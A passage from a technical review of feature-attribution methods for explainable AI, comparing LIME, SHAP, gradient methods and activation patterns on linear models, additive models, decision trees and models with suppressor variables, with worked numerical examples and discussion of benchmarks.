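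Suppose x₁ has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, and we want to explain the log-odds at (5, 1). LIME gives x₁ a coefficient of 8. Dividing by the standard deviation gives 8/4 = 2, and multiplying by the value of x₁ gives a contribution of 2 × 5 = 10. SHAP gives x₁ a value of 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, and adding back the average contribution of 2 × 3 = 6 also gives 10. A benchmark that compared the unconverted 8 and 4 with the model's coefficient of 2 would mark both as wrong, even though both methods worked as designed.

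The objection also applies to OpenXAI's treatment of SHAP. Ranking features instead of comparing sizes doesn't avoid it, because multiplying by the input changes the order. The objection applies less to the experiments by Han and colleagues, which compared every explanation with both the weights and the weights times the input.

Still, conversion tests only whether a method computes what its designers intended. If people read SHAP values as weights, the unconverted comparison correctly shows that they will be misled. Conversion can also hide errors, since multiplying LIME's coefficient by a feature value of zero gives zero however wrong the coefficient is. The results also depend on the distance measure. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments, LIME and a related method, MAPLE, swapped ranks when the measure changed from cosine to Euclidean distance.

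### XAI-Units

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite answer key. Lee and colleagues built small neural networks by hand, each with one known behaviour, to serve as the equivalent of software unit tests. The simplest network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. They define a feature's correct attribution as its contribution, which is the drop in output when the feature is set to zero.

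By this standard, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and LIME with an ordinary linear fit all had an error of 0.000. Gradient × Input is perfect in XAI-Units but close to random in OpenXAI's HELOC test, although both tests start from a linear score. XAI-Units didn't include Vanilla Gradients or SmoothGrad in this comparison, but both methods would fail whenever the contributions differ from the weights.

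OpenXAI's synthetic data come with a list of the features that determined each label, and a theorem in the paper guarantees that an accurate model will use those features. Lee and colleagues reply that training produces imperfect models, which may not use them. Hand-built networks also avoid this problem. The criticism doesn't affect OpenXAI's logistic-regression scores, because their ground truth comes from the trained model itself.

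Another unit test extends the choice between log-odds and probability to models with several classes. These models compute a score for each class, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. The test includes features that do only this, and penalises any attribution to them.

For example, let class A have the logit 2x₁ + 4x₃ and class B the logit x₂ + 4x₃. The log-odds of A against B are 2x₁ − x₂, as in the running example, so x₃ has no effect on the probabilities. But the gradient of A's logit is (2, 0, 4), which makes x₃ look like the most important feature. A tester who wants attributions for the log-odds has to apply the method to the difference between the two logits.

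DeepLIFT, an attribution method outside Han and colleagues' framework, failed this test in its default Captum version, with an average error of 62.9 when it explained the probabilities. The error fell to 0.991 when it explained the logits, and to 0.000 when Lee and colleagues also normalised the attributions. DeepLIFT's designers recommend this normalisation for logits, but Captum applied it to the probabilities. It subtracts each feature's average attribution across the classes. In the example, with a baseline of zero and every feature equal to 1, it turns (2, 0, 4) into (1, −0.5, 0), which is half the log-odds weights.

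## Additive models and decision trees

Linear models are not the only ones that people can read. A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up a separate curve for each feature:

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

The components of a generalized additive model (GAM) are curves. In a GAM for house prices, one component might rise steeply with floor area and then flatten, and a plot of it shows the entire contribution of floor area to the predicted price. A linear model is a GAM whose components are all straight lines.

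If G, the set of surrogates a method may choose from, contains only linear functions, a GAM with a curved component lies outside it, and the definition of model recovery doesn't apply. If G contains all GAMs, the same model is a valid test case. So a tester can't determine whether a method recovers a model without first specifying G.

### A curve seen one point at a time

The function f(x) = x₁² + x₂ outputs 11 at the input (3, 2). With a baseline of zero, switching on x₁ adds 9 whether x₂ is on or off, and switching on x₂ always adds 2. The Shapley values are therefore (9, 2), which are the values of the components x₁² and x₂ at this input.

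The Shapley values at a single input don't determine the shape of a model. The functions x₁² + x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂ both have Shapley values of (9, 2) at (3, 2), but at (1, 2) the first has (1, 2) and the second has (3, 2). If we compute Shapley values for the first function at many inputs and plot the attribution of x₁ against x₁, the points trace out a parabola.

Attributions recover each term of an additive model only up to a constant. For f = x₁² + x₂ with a baseline of 1 for each feature, the attribution of x₁ is x₁² − 1, which is the original curve shifted down by one. No method that relies only on the outputs of f can determine the constant, because (x₁² + 7) + (x₂ − 7) is the same function.

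The plain gradient at (3, 2) is (6, 1). In a GAM, the derivative for x₁ depends only on x₁, so gradients at many inputs recover the slope 2x₁, and integrating it gives x₁² up to a constant. Gradients and Shapley values therefore carry the same information about a smooth GAM. Gradient × Input returns (18, 2), because multiplying the slope 2x₁ by x₁ gives twice x₁². Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, which agreed with Gradient × Input on linear models, both return (9, 2) here.

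A method whose surrogate is itself a GAM could recover both curves from a single input. Gaussian noise can produce any value of x₁ and x₂, so a fit to enough noisy copies would determine each component up to a constant. On/off noise wouldn't be enough, since it samples x₁ only at 0 and 3.

### Interactions

Adding the term x₁x₂ introduces an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. No sum of single-feature curves can reproduce it. A GAM of order n allows components that each depend on up to n features, so the new model has order 2.

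At (3, 2) the output is now 9 + 2 + 6 = 17. x₁ contributes 9 if it is added first and 15 if it is added after x₂, because its contribution then includes the interaction. The average is 12. x₂ contributes 2 if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, for an average of 5. Each feature gets its own component plus half of the interaction.

| Method, at the input (3, 2) | x₁² + x₂ | x₁² + x₂ + x₁x₂ |
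|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, C-LIME | (6, 1) | (8, 4) |
| Gradient × Input | (18, 2) | (24, 8) |
| Occlusion | (9, 2) | (15, 8) |
| Integrated Gradients | (9, 2) | (12, 5) |
| Shapley values | (9, 2) | (12, 5) |

Occlusion assigns the whole interaction to each feature, so its attributions add up to 23. Integrated Gradients also splits x₁x₂ equally, but only because both features have the same power. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), it gives x₂ twice as much as x₁, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each.

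The equal split hides the interaction. The model x₁² + x₁ + 2.5x₂ has no interaction, yet it has the same Shapley values, (12, 5), at (3, 2). The split can also hide a feature's effect. The attribution of x₁ is x₁² + x₁x₂/2, which is 9 − 9 = 0 at (3, −6), although setting x₁ to zero there would change the output from −15 to −6. Because this attribution also depends on x₂, plotting it against x₁ for many inputs gives a cloud of points instead of a curve.

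### Giving interactions their own numbers

The obvious remedy is to report the interaction separately. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) defines n-Shapley values, which give a number to every group of up to n features and equal the ordinary Shapley values when n = 1. With n = 2 and two features, the number for the pair is the output with both on, minus the two outputs with only one on, plus the output with neither on. In the example this is 17 − 9 − 2 + 0 = 6. Subtracting half of it from each feature's Shapley value turns (12, 5) into (9, 2), so the explanation consists of 9, 2 and 6, which are the three terms of the model.

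Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this works in general. If f is a GAM of order n, its n-Shapley values are the values of its components at the input. Two other ways of scoring interactions, Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap, then give the same numbers. If the explanation's order is lower than the model's, the interactions it leaves out are spread over the scores of smaller groups of features. Ordinary Shapley values, for example, give each feature in a three-way interaction a third of it.

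The theorem guarantees only *a* representation of f as a GAM, because interactions make the components even less unique than an arbitrary constant does. With a baseline of (1, 1), the 2-Shapley values in the example are 10, 2 and 2, and the baseline output is 3. The interaction shrinks from 6 to 2 because (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) replaces x₁x₂. The remainder moves into the other components, so both versions describe the same function.

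Whether the theorem applies also depends on how features are switched off. It covers conditional Shapley values only if the features are independent. For example, if f = x₁ + x₂ and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional Shapley value of x₁ is 1.4x₁ − 0.4x₂. Because this value depends on x₂, the model appears to have an interaction when it has none.

In practice, recovery at order 1 seems to work well. Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM on US census data about travel to work and ran KernelSHAP with its default settings. For one feature, whose component was a step function, the attributions matched the component almost exactly. Recovery at higher orders is harder because the number of feature groups grows exponentially and estimates of large interactions are noisy. Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate the interaction in a three-dimensional checkerboard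 pattern precisely, but in seven dimensions they could only detect it, because a precise estimate would have taken an impractical number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates included interactions among smaller groups of features that weren't in the function.

They also conclude that Shapley values "do not perform any kind of local function approximation", citing Han and colleagues, whose framework includes KernelSHAP. The apparent contradiction between the two papers is mostly about the word "local". KernelSHAP does fit a surrogate to f under on/off noise, but with a zero baseline, the fit at (3, 2) uses only the values of f at (0, 0), (3, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2). If f changed everywhere else, even right next to the input, the Shapley values would stay the same, while the gradient could take any value.

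### Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments

Carmichael and Scheirer tested how well five explainers recover additive models, many of which include interactions. The explainers were LIME, SHAP, SHAPR (a version of SHAP for dependent features), MAPLE (which fits a local linear model with the help of a random forest), and the partial dependence plot (PDP). A PDP sets one feature to a given value throughout a dataset and averages the model's outputs.

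They generated 2,000 random formulas, such as x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, with between 2 and 1,024 features. They also trained GAMs and additive neural networks on data about Boston house prices, criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and home-equity credit (FICO's HELOC data). Finally, they trained a small convolutional network on shrunken MNIST images of handwritten digits.

An explainer that returns one number per feature gives no separate value to compare with an interaction. The MatchEffects algorithm therefore groups components and attributions that share a feature, then compares the total of the components with the total of the attributions in each group. If a model has a component for features 1 and 2 together, the attributions for those features should sum to that component's value. Carmichael and Scheirer, who developed the algorithm, convert each explainer's output to contributions before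 comparing.

The table shows the average cosine distance from the true contributions. They didn't run SHAPR on the datasets with categorical features.

| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, neural network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
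| COMPAS, neural network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, neural network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem would lead us to expect SHAP's tiny errors. Exact SHAP values should have no error in this test, even on models with interactions. By linearity, the attributions in a group depend only on that group's components. By completeness, they add up to the group's output minus its average, which Carmichael and Scheirer add back.

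On the random formulas, the errors of all five explainers nevertheless grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. For SHAP, the cause is probably approximation, since Carmichael and Scheirer replaced the background data with a summary of 100 points, and KernelSHAP can try only a small share of the on/off patterns when there are many features. The way SHAP splits an interaction can't be the cause, because the test compares only the total for each group. For x₁² + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (3, 2), all the terms fall into one group, so (12, 5) passes, and so would (17, 0), which has the same total. A second score flags loose matches, but it depends only on which features each component involves, so it would be the same for both explanations.

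LIME seemed to improve as features were added, but only because it failed to produce explanations for the harder formulas. It produced explanations for 39 per cent of the models, compared with 91 per cent for SHAP.

The conversions also account for part of SHAP's lead. The average that Carmichael and Scheirer add back comes from the true components, so it includes their arbitrary constants. For example, x₁² + x₂ can be split into x₁² and x₂, or into x₁² + 7 and x₂ − 7. The true contributions at (3, 2) are (9, 2) in the first version and (16, −5) in the second, and SHAP matches whichever version the model's code contains. LIME uses only the outputs, which are the same in both versions, so it can't match both.

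PDP has a similar disadvantage. For a GAM without interactions, its curves have exactly the right shape but include the average of all the other components. Carmichael and Scheirer describe conversions for the other four explainers but not for PDP, which may account for much of its error. They do note that some of the explained curves had the right shape at the wrong height.

For LIME and MAPLE, the conversion multiplies a slope by the feature's value. This is correct for a straight line through zero, but for x₁² at x₁ = 3, it turns the correct slope of 6 into a contribution of 18, twice the true one. Some failures came from the methods themselves, though. One input to the Boston network was a variable derived from the proportion of Black residents in each town. SHAP tracked this variable's effect closely, while LIME captured little more than its average contribution and MAPLE missed the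 effect entirely.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the work, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) explain that they didn't use gradients as the ground truth because a derivative can be negative when the contribution is positive. For example, x₁² at x₁ = −3 has a gradient of −6 and a contribution of 9. Weights and contributions in a linear model differ in the same way.

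They also asked whether accurate explainers are faithful. An explainer is accurate here if its attributions add up to roughly the model's output. For x₁² + x₂ at (3, 2), the attributions (2, 9) are perfectly accurate because they sum to 11, but they swap the two features' contributions. Across the seven rows of the table, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. It was at least 0.8 in four rows and below 0.5 in the other three. With only four or five explainers in each row, these figures can't establish how strong the link usually is, but they do support the conclusion that accuracy doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

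### Trees and the weaker check

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as whether income is above 30,000, and outputs a fixed value at the end of each path. The output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients therefore return zero for every feature of every tree if they use the gradients that software computes.

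C-LIME does better than SmoothGrad on trees because it uses the model's outputs rather than its gradients. For a tree that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, C-LIME with Gaussian noise (σ = 1) centered on the jump gives a slope of about 0.4, while SmoothGrad gives 0. The two methods disagree even with unlimited samples because Stein's lemma, which makes them agree on smooth functions, doesn't hold for functions with jumps.

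No linear surrogate equals a tree, so testers usually check only that features the model uses get a nonzero score and features it doesn't use get zero. Ribeiro and colleagues' recall test, which LIME did well on, covers the first requirement. Recall doesn't penalise false positives, so the test was meaningful only because it limited the number of words in an explanation. Without that limit, an explanation that listed every word in a review would score 100 per cent.

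Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME assigns zero to any feature that a bounded model ignores. But they also found that it produces misleading artefacts on models whose output, like a decision tree's, is constant within boxes of the input space.

LIME's binning alone can give a coefficient the wrong sign. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if x₁ is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and the bins for x₁ run from 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. If the samples are spread evenly within each bin, the average outputs are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. For any input in the second bin, the coefficient of x₁ is 0.5 minus the average of the other three, or −1/6. At x₁ = 1.9, the output is 1 only because x₁ is above the threshold, yet the negative coefficient implies that x₁ lowers the output. LIME gives the same explanation at x₁ = 1.1, where the output is 0.

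### Features that matter elsewhere in the model

Saying that a tree "uses" a feature is ambiguous, because the feature may matter on one path and not on another. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) propose a stricter standard for a single prediction. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, where dropping any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

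One of their classifiers outputs x₂ if x₁ is on and x₃ if x₁ is off. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and fixing x₁ and x₂ at these values guarantees that output, so x₃ is irrelevant. They average uniformly over the possible values of features outside the coalition, which gives Shapley values of −1/4, −3/8 and 1/8 for x₁, x₂ and x₃. The irrelevant feature x₃ therefore gets a nonzero score, though here it is the smallest in magnitude.

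An irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give a tree with four on/off features that outputs 1 when x₁ is off and exactly one of the other three is on. With all four off, the output is 0. It stays 0 if x₁ is switched on, as long as the others remain off, so x₁ is irrelevant and the other three are relevant. Yet x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.172, while the others have −0.120 each.

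The score is positive because the average output over all 16 inputs is 3/16, and fixing x₁ at "off" doubles it to 3/8. The other features then bring it down to 0. The sign of the score shows that x₁ pushed the output towards 1, away from the actual output of 0. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this as a defence of the score, because x₁ plays no part in setting the prediction to 0 or in changing it. They have a point about rankings, since a chart that sorts features by the size of their scores would put x₁ first.

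But the model does use x₁. If x₄ were on, switching x₁ on would change the output from 1 to 0. With this way of averaging, Shapley values give zero to any feature the model never uses, so the example passes the weaker check. It fails only if an explanation of one prediction should ignore the model's behavior on other inputs. Shapley values are designed to compare the prediction with an average over those inputs.

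Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on/off features. In 61.7 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9 per cent an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. Of all individual predictions, about 10 per cent had the first kind of misranking and 0.16 per cent had the second. It is hard to say what these rates imply for trained models, which aren't a random sample of all possible functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings exist for any number of features.

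These results concern exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva had also found that the rankings from the SHAP software almost never matched the exact ones on their classifiers, which is a separate problem.

### A relevant feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss an even smaller example, a regression tree with two on/off features. If x₁ is on, the output is 1. If x₁ is off, the output is 1.5 when x₂ is on and −0.5 when x₂ is off. When both features are on, x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, so it is the only relevant feature. But x₁ has a Shapley value of 0, and x₂ has a Shapley value of 0.25.

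The average output is 0.75. Fixing x₁ first raises it by 0.25, to 1. Fixing x₂ first instead raises it from 0.75 to 1.25, and fixing x₁ afterwards lowers it by 0.25, so the two effects of x₁ cancel.

The same thing happened to x₁² + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (3, −6). Any tree is a GAM with interactions of order at most the number of tests on its longest path, because each path depends only on the features it tests. This tree equals −0.5 + 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Its 2-Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0.25 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and −0.5 for the pair. None of these is zero, and the last two cancel, so x₂ makes no difference once x₁ is on. By Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem, such values at enough inputs recover the whole tree.

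So the misleading zero comes from forcing an order-2 model into an order-1 explanation. Jumps in the model's output aren't the cause, since the polynomial is smooth and gives the same scores. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the criticism to Lipschitz-continuous models, whose outputs can't change faster than some fixed rate. However, higher-order explanations are harder to read. The classifier with four features needs order 4, and an explanation with 15 numbers is hardly easier to read than a table of the classifier's 16 outputs.

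### Corrected scores

The critics Huang and Marques-Silva first suggested a different remedy, a measure that gives irrelevant features a score of zero but requires listing all the abductive explanations. They admitted it would be difficult to compute for complex models. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, lists several later proposals that also use abductive explanations.

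Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, then argued that Shapley values themselves are sound and that the fault lies in the characteristic function, the rule that gives each set of features a value. In SHAP, the value of a set is the average output when its features are fixed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead uses a rule modelled on voting games, where a set wins and has a value of 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and has a value of 0 otherwise.

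With this rule, the regression tree's scores at (1, 1) are (1, 0), and the four-feature classifier's scores are 0 for x₁ and 1/3 for each of the others. Both results agree with relevance. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also considers the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power, which averages over sets of features rather than orderings. In separate work, *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of how to assign responsibility for the answers to database queries, proposes measures derived from the Shapley value as possible fixes for the SHAP score's drawbacks.

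*Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) shows that two trees with the same predictions always get the same corrected scores. This does little to distinguish the corrected scores from exact SHAP scores, which have the same property if the averages are taken over the same inputs. Exact SHAP scores then depend only on the function the tree computes.

The corrected scores also do badly on the model that the recovery check began with. Take f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ with binary features at (1, 1, 1). Changing any feature changes the output, so only fixing all three guarantees the same output, and each feature gets a score of 1/3. The scores would be the same if the weight of 3 were 3,000. Létoffé and colleagues allow a tolerance for regression models, so that small changes in the output don't count. With a tolerance of 1, fixing x₁ and x₂ is enough and the scores become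 (1/2, 1/2, 0). These scores still don't show the signs of the weights or that x₁ has a larger weight than x₂.

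## A linear model that uses a feature unrelated to the outcome

A method can recover a linear model exactly and still mislead people who treat the result as information about the world, because an accurate model may need a feature that has no relation to the outcome.

Suppose a model predicts z, the severity of a disease, from two measurements. The first, x₁ = z + h, is the level of a blood marker, which rises with the disease from a baseline h that varies between people. The second, x₂ = h, is the baseline alone. If z and h are independent, x₂ by itself gives no information about the disease. But f(x) = x₁ − x₂ equals z for every patient, which no model using x₁ alone can match. This perfect model gives x₂ a weight of −1, equal in magnitude to the weight of x₁.

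Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from x₁. Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME all return (1, −1) here, so they pass the recovery check. A doctor who sees the −1 might wrongly conclude that a high x₂ protects against the disease. Contributions could mislead the doctor in the same way. For a patient with z = 1 and h = 3, the inputs are (4, 3), the output is 1 and the contributions are (4, −3).

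### Weights and patterns

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described this problem in brain research, where scientists train linear classifiers to tell two experimental conditions apart. In their example, one channel records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. They write that if both channels have nonzero weights, we can infer only that the signal is present in at least one of them.

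Whether this matters depends on the goal. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs the most accurate estimate of the brain's state, which the weights provide. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which channels contain the signal, and a map of the weights could point to the wrong tissue.

The uninformative channel can even have the larger weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear classifier, which reaches a correlation of 0.92, gives the second channel twice the weight of the first.

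Their remedy is to convert the weights w into what they call an activation pattern:

a = Σₓw / Var(f(x)),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data. Each entry is the covariance between a feature and the model's output, divided by the variance of the output. In the disease example, the output is z. The covariance of x₁ with z is Var(z), because h is independent of z, and the covariance of x₂ with z is zero. The pattern is therefore (1, 0).

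Haufe and colleagues prove that this is the only vector a for which the data equal a·f(x) plus noise uncorrelated with the output. Here the noise is (h, h), the baseline that both measurements share.

The weight of −1 on x₂ means that the output falls by one if someone raises the number entered for x₂ by one and leaves x₁ alone. The pattern instead describes differences between patients. Patients whose output is higher by one have, on average, an x₁ that is higher by one and the same x₂.

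C-LIME's formula removes the effect of correlated noise, but the pattern keeps the correlations by design, because it uses the covariance of the real data, Σₓ. A reader who knows Σₓ can convert a linear model's pattern back into weights if Σₓ is invertible. Without Σₓ, a reader could easily mistake the pattern (1, 0) for the model f(x) = x₁, whose predictions would be wrong by h.

If the features are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is proportional to the feature's weight times its variance. The two explanations then agree about which features matter and in which direction, though not necessarily about how much.

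Brain researchers have adopted the conversion. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, applies it to models that predict behaviour from the connections between 400 brain regions, on the grounds that the raw weights can't be interpreted directly.

### PatternNet's linear test

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) started from nearly the same premise as Han and colleagues. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, they argue that an explanation method for neural networks should work on linear models, because these are the simplest neural networks. Their test data have the same form as the disease example, and the correct weights are again (1, −1). But they want a method to return the signal, the part of the input that carries information about the output. For the patient with inputs (4, 3),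 the signal is (1, 0), and they call the remaining (3, 3) the distractor.

They distinguish the signal from the function (the weights) and from the attribution (the signal multiplied by the weights). Vanilla Gradients returns the function. So do DeConvNet and Guided BackProp on a linear model, although their designers wanted to show which input pattern had activated the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back through a network, multiplies the weights by the whole input and gives (4, −3). The distractor adds 3 to each input, and these additions cancel in the prediction but remain in the explanation.

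Kindermans and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier methods they cite for deep networks, including SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, solves the example. The SmoothGrad output that passes the recovery check fails their test. Under their classification, that output describes the function correctly and would be wrong only as a description of the signal.

To score an estimate of the signal, they subtract it from the input and find the linear combination of what remains that correlates best with the output. The score is one minus that correlation. In the disease example, subtracting the true signal leaves (h, h), which is uncorrelated with z, so the score is 1. An estimate that points in the direction of the weights is (z/2, −z/2), which leaves h + z/2 in both features. If z and h have the same variance, the correlation between h + z/2 and z is 0.45, so the score is 0.55.

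PatternNet, their own method, works like the gradient calculation but replaces the weights in each layer with patterns learned from data. A second version, PatternAttribution, uses the product of the weights and patterns instead. On a linear model, PatternNet returns the pattern of Haufe and colleagues, so it gives the correct answer in the example.

In the later layers of VGG-16, a large image classifier, they found that estimates based on the weights scored little better than random directions. They also replaced patches of each image in the order given by the attributions and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. A pattern adapted to the network's on/off units did best, while the plain linear pattern did worse than treating the whole input as signal.

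The patch test is odd evidence for a method meant to ignore distractors. In the disease example, replacing x₂ with zero moves the patient's prediction from 1 to 4, so a test that gives higher scores for larger changes would favour an explanation that highlights the suppressor.

### Benchmarks with suppressor variables

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark based on the objection in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*. They propose that a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By this definition, x₂ is unimportant, whatever its weight.

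The experiment used generated images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. A signal in the upper left and lower left corners distinguished the classes. A distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left. The experiment included 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Logistic regressions trained on these datasets were almost always right at the highest strength.

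They then measured how well each explanation method separated signal pixels from the rest. The main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen other pixel, where guessing gives 0.5. The linear pattern, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and FIRM (explained below) came close to 1 at the highest strength. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. LIME levelled off at around 0.6, and so did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and records how much worse the model performs. Permutation importance and LRP gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which had no signal, than to the lower left, which had only signal.

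The linear pattern scored best partly because the benchmark defined the correct pixels as those where the signal's activation pattern was nonzero, and the linear pattern estimates that activation pattern. Its score therefore mostly shows how well the activation pattern can be estimated from 800 training images. The benchmark is more informative about the other methods. LIME's result can't be due to binning, because Wilming and colleagues switched binning off.

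Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, used algebra instead of simulation. They took two features with correlated noise, only the first of which depends on the class, and derived what each method returns for the best possible classifier. With a noise correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the classifier's weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the weight of the second feature, the suppressor, is slightly larger in magnitude than that of the informative feature.

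Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, partial dependence plots and permutation importance give the suppressor a nonzero score. In the disease example with z and h of variance 1, shuffling x₂ between patients raises the average squared error from 0 to 2. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, also involve the suppressor. The smallest change that brings the output for (4, 3) down to zero is to (3.5, 3.5), which adds 0.5 to x₂ even though changing x₂ would not affect the patient's disease.

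The linear pattern and FIRM give the suppressor zero. FIRM takes the model's average output at each value of a feature and measures how much this average varies. In the disease example, the average output is the average of z at every value of x₂, so it doesn't vary. M-plots, which draw these averages as a curve, are flat for the same reason. Shapley values also give the suppressor zero if they divide up the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains and are calculated from one trained model, without retraining it for every set of features.

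Two of the paper's formulas contain mistakes that don't affect these conclusions. For Integrated Gradients, the paper gives ½w(x² − b²), where w is the weight and b is the baseline, but the correct attribution for a linear model is w(x − b). The formula for the linear pattern omits the variance of the class signal, so it would wrongly give x₁ zero as well when both features contain exactly the same noise.

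Neither paper establishes how common the problem is. Wilming and colleagues wrote in the 2021 benchmark that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. Real suppressors will also seldom be perfectly independent of the outcome, and they concede in the 2023 paper that the correct score is unclear in that case.

### The demand for a formal definition

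In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues turn the definition of importance into a requirement for explanation methods. A method has the statistical association property if it gives nonzero scores only to features associated with the outcome. They argue that the usual purposes of explanations, including checking models, making scientific discoveries and choosing interventions, depend on this property.

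They apply the same criticism to models that people consider interpretable. Linear models, additive models and decision trees can all use suppressors, so reading their parameters directly can be as misleading as reading an attribution. This undermines the recovery check's premise that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, at least for anyone who wants to learn about the data.

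One of their examples concerns a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. Suppose x₁ is a test score that depends on ability z and on an unfair advantage h that one group has, and x₂ records that advantage. The model x₁ − x₂ uses group membership only to remove its effect from the score, so its output is independent of the group, unlike x₁ alone. An auditor who sees only the weight of −1 on x₂ might demand a change that makes the model less fair.

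Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start with what a particular user needs to know, define the problem formally, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. A regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a physician whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which features the model uses at all. Haufe and colleagues don't think one explanation can serve all three. PatternLocal is one of the methods they consider promising, and they say it has the association property under well-defined conditions. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* introduced it in 2025 to extend the linear pattern to local explanations of nonlinear models.

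The property is a weak guarantee, since an explanation that gave every feature a score of zero would have it. Haufe and colleagues accept this and call the property necessary but not sufficient.

The property is probably not necessary. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the results of two fair coin tosses, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each coin is independent of the outcome, so a method with the property must give both a score of zero, even though together they determine the outcome. Wilming and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that in nonlinear problems the information may lie in the dependencies between features, and left a better definition to future work.

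### Correlated features and two kinds of Shapley value

A similar dispute arises over features that the model doesn't use. In an earlier example, f(x) = x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and how Shapley values divide it depends on the rule for features whose values are unknown.

The interventional rule draws the unknown features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known features' values. If only x₂ is known, the expected output is the average of x₁, which is 0. If x₁ is known, the output is 1. So x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, x₂ adds nothing, and the Shapley values are (1, 0).

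The conditional rule, also called the observational rule, takes the correlation into account. Given only that x₂ = 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.8, so the expected output is 0.8.

| Known features | Interventional expected output | Conditional expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if second, for an average of 0.6. x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if second, for an average of 0.4. The conditional Shapley values are therefore (0.6, 0.4). They fail the recovery check by design, because they credit any feature that helps predict the output.

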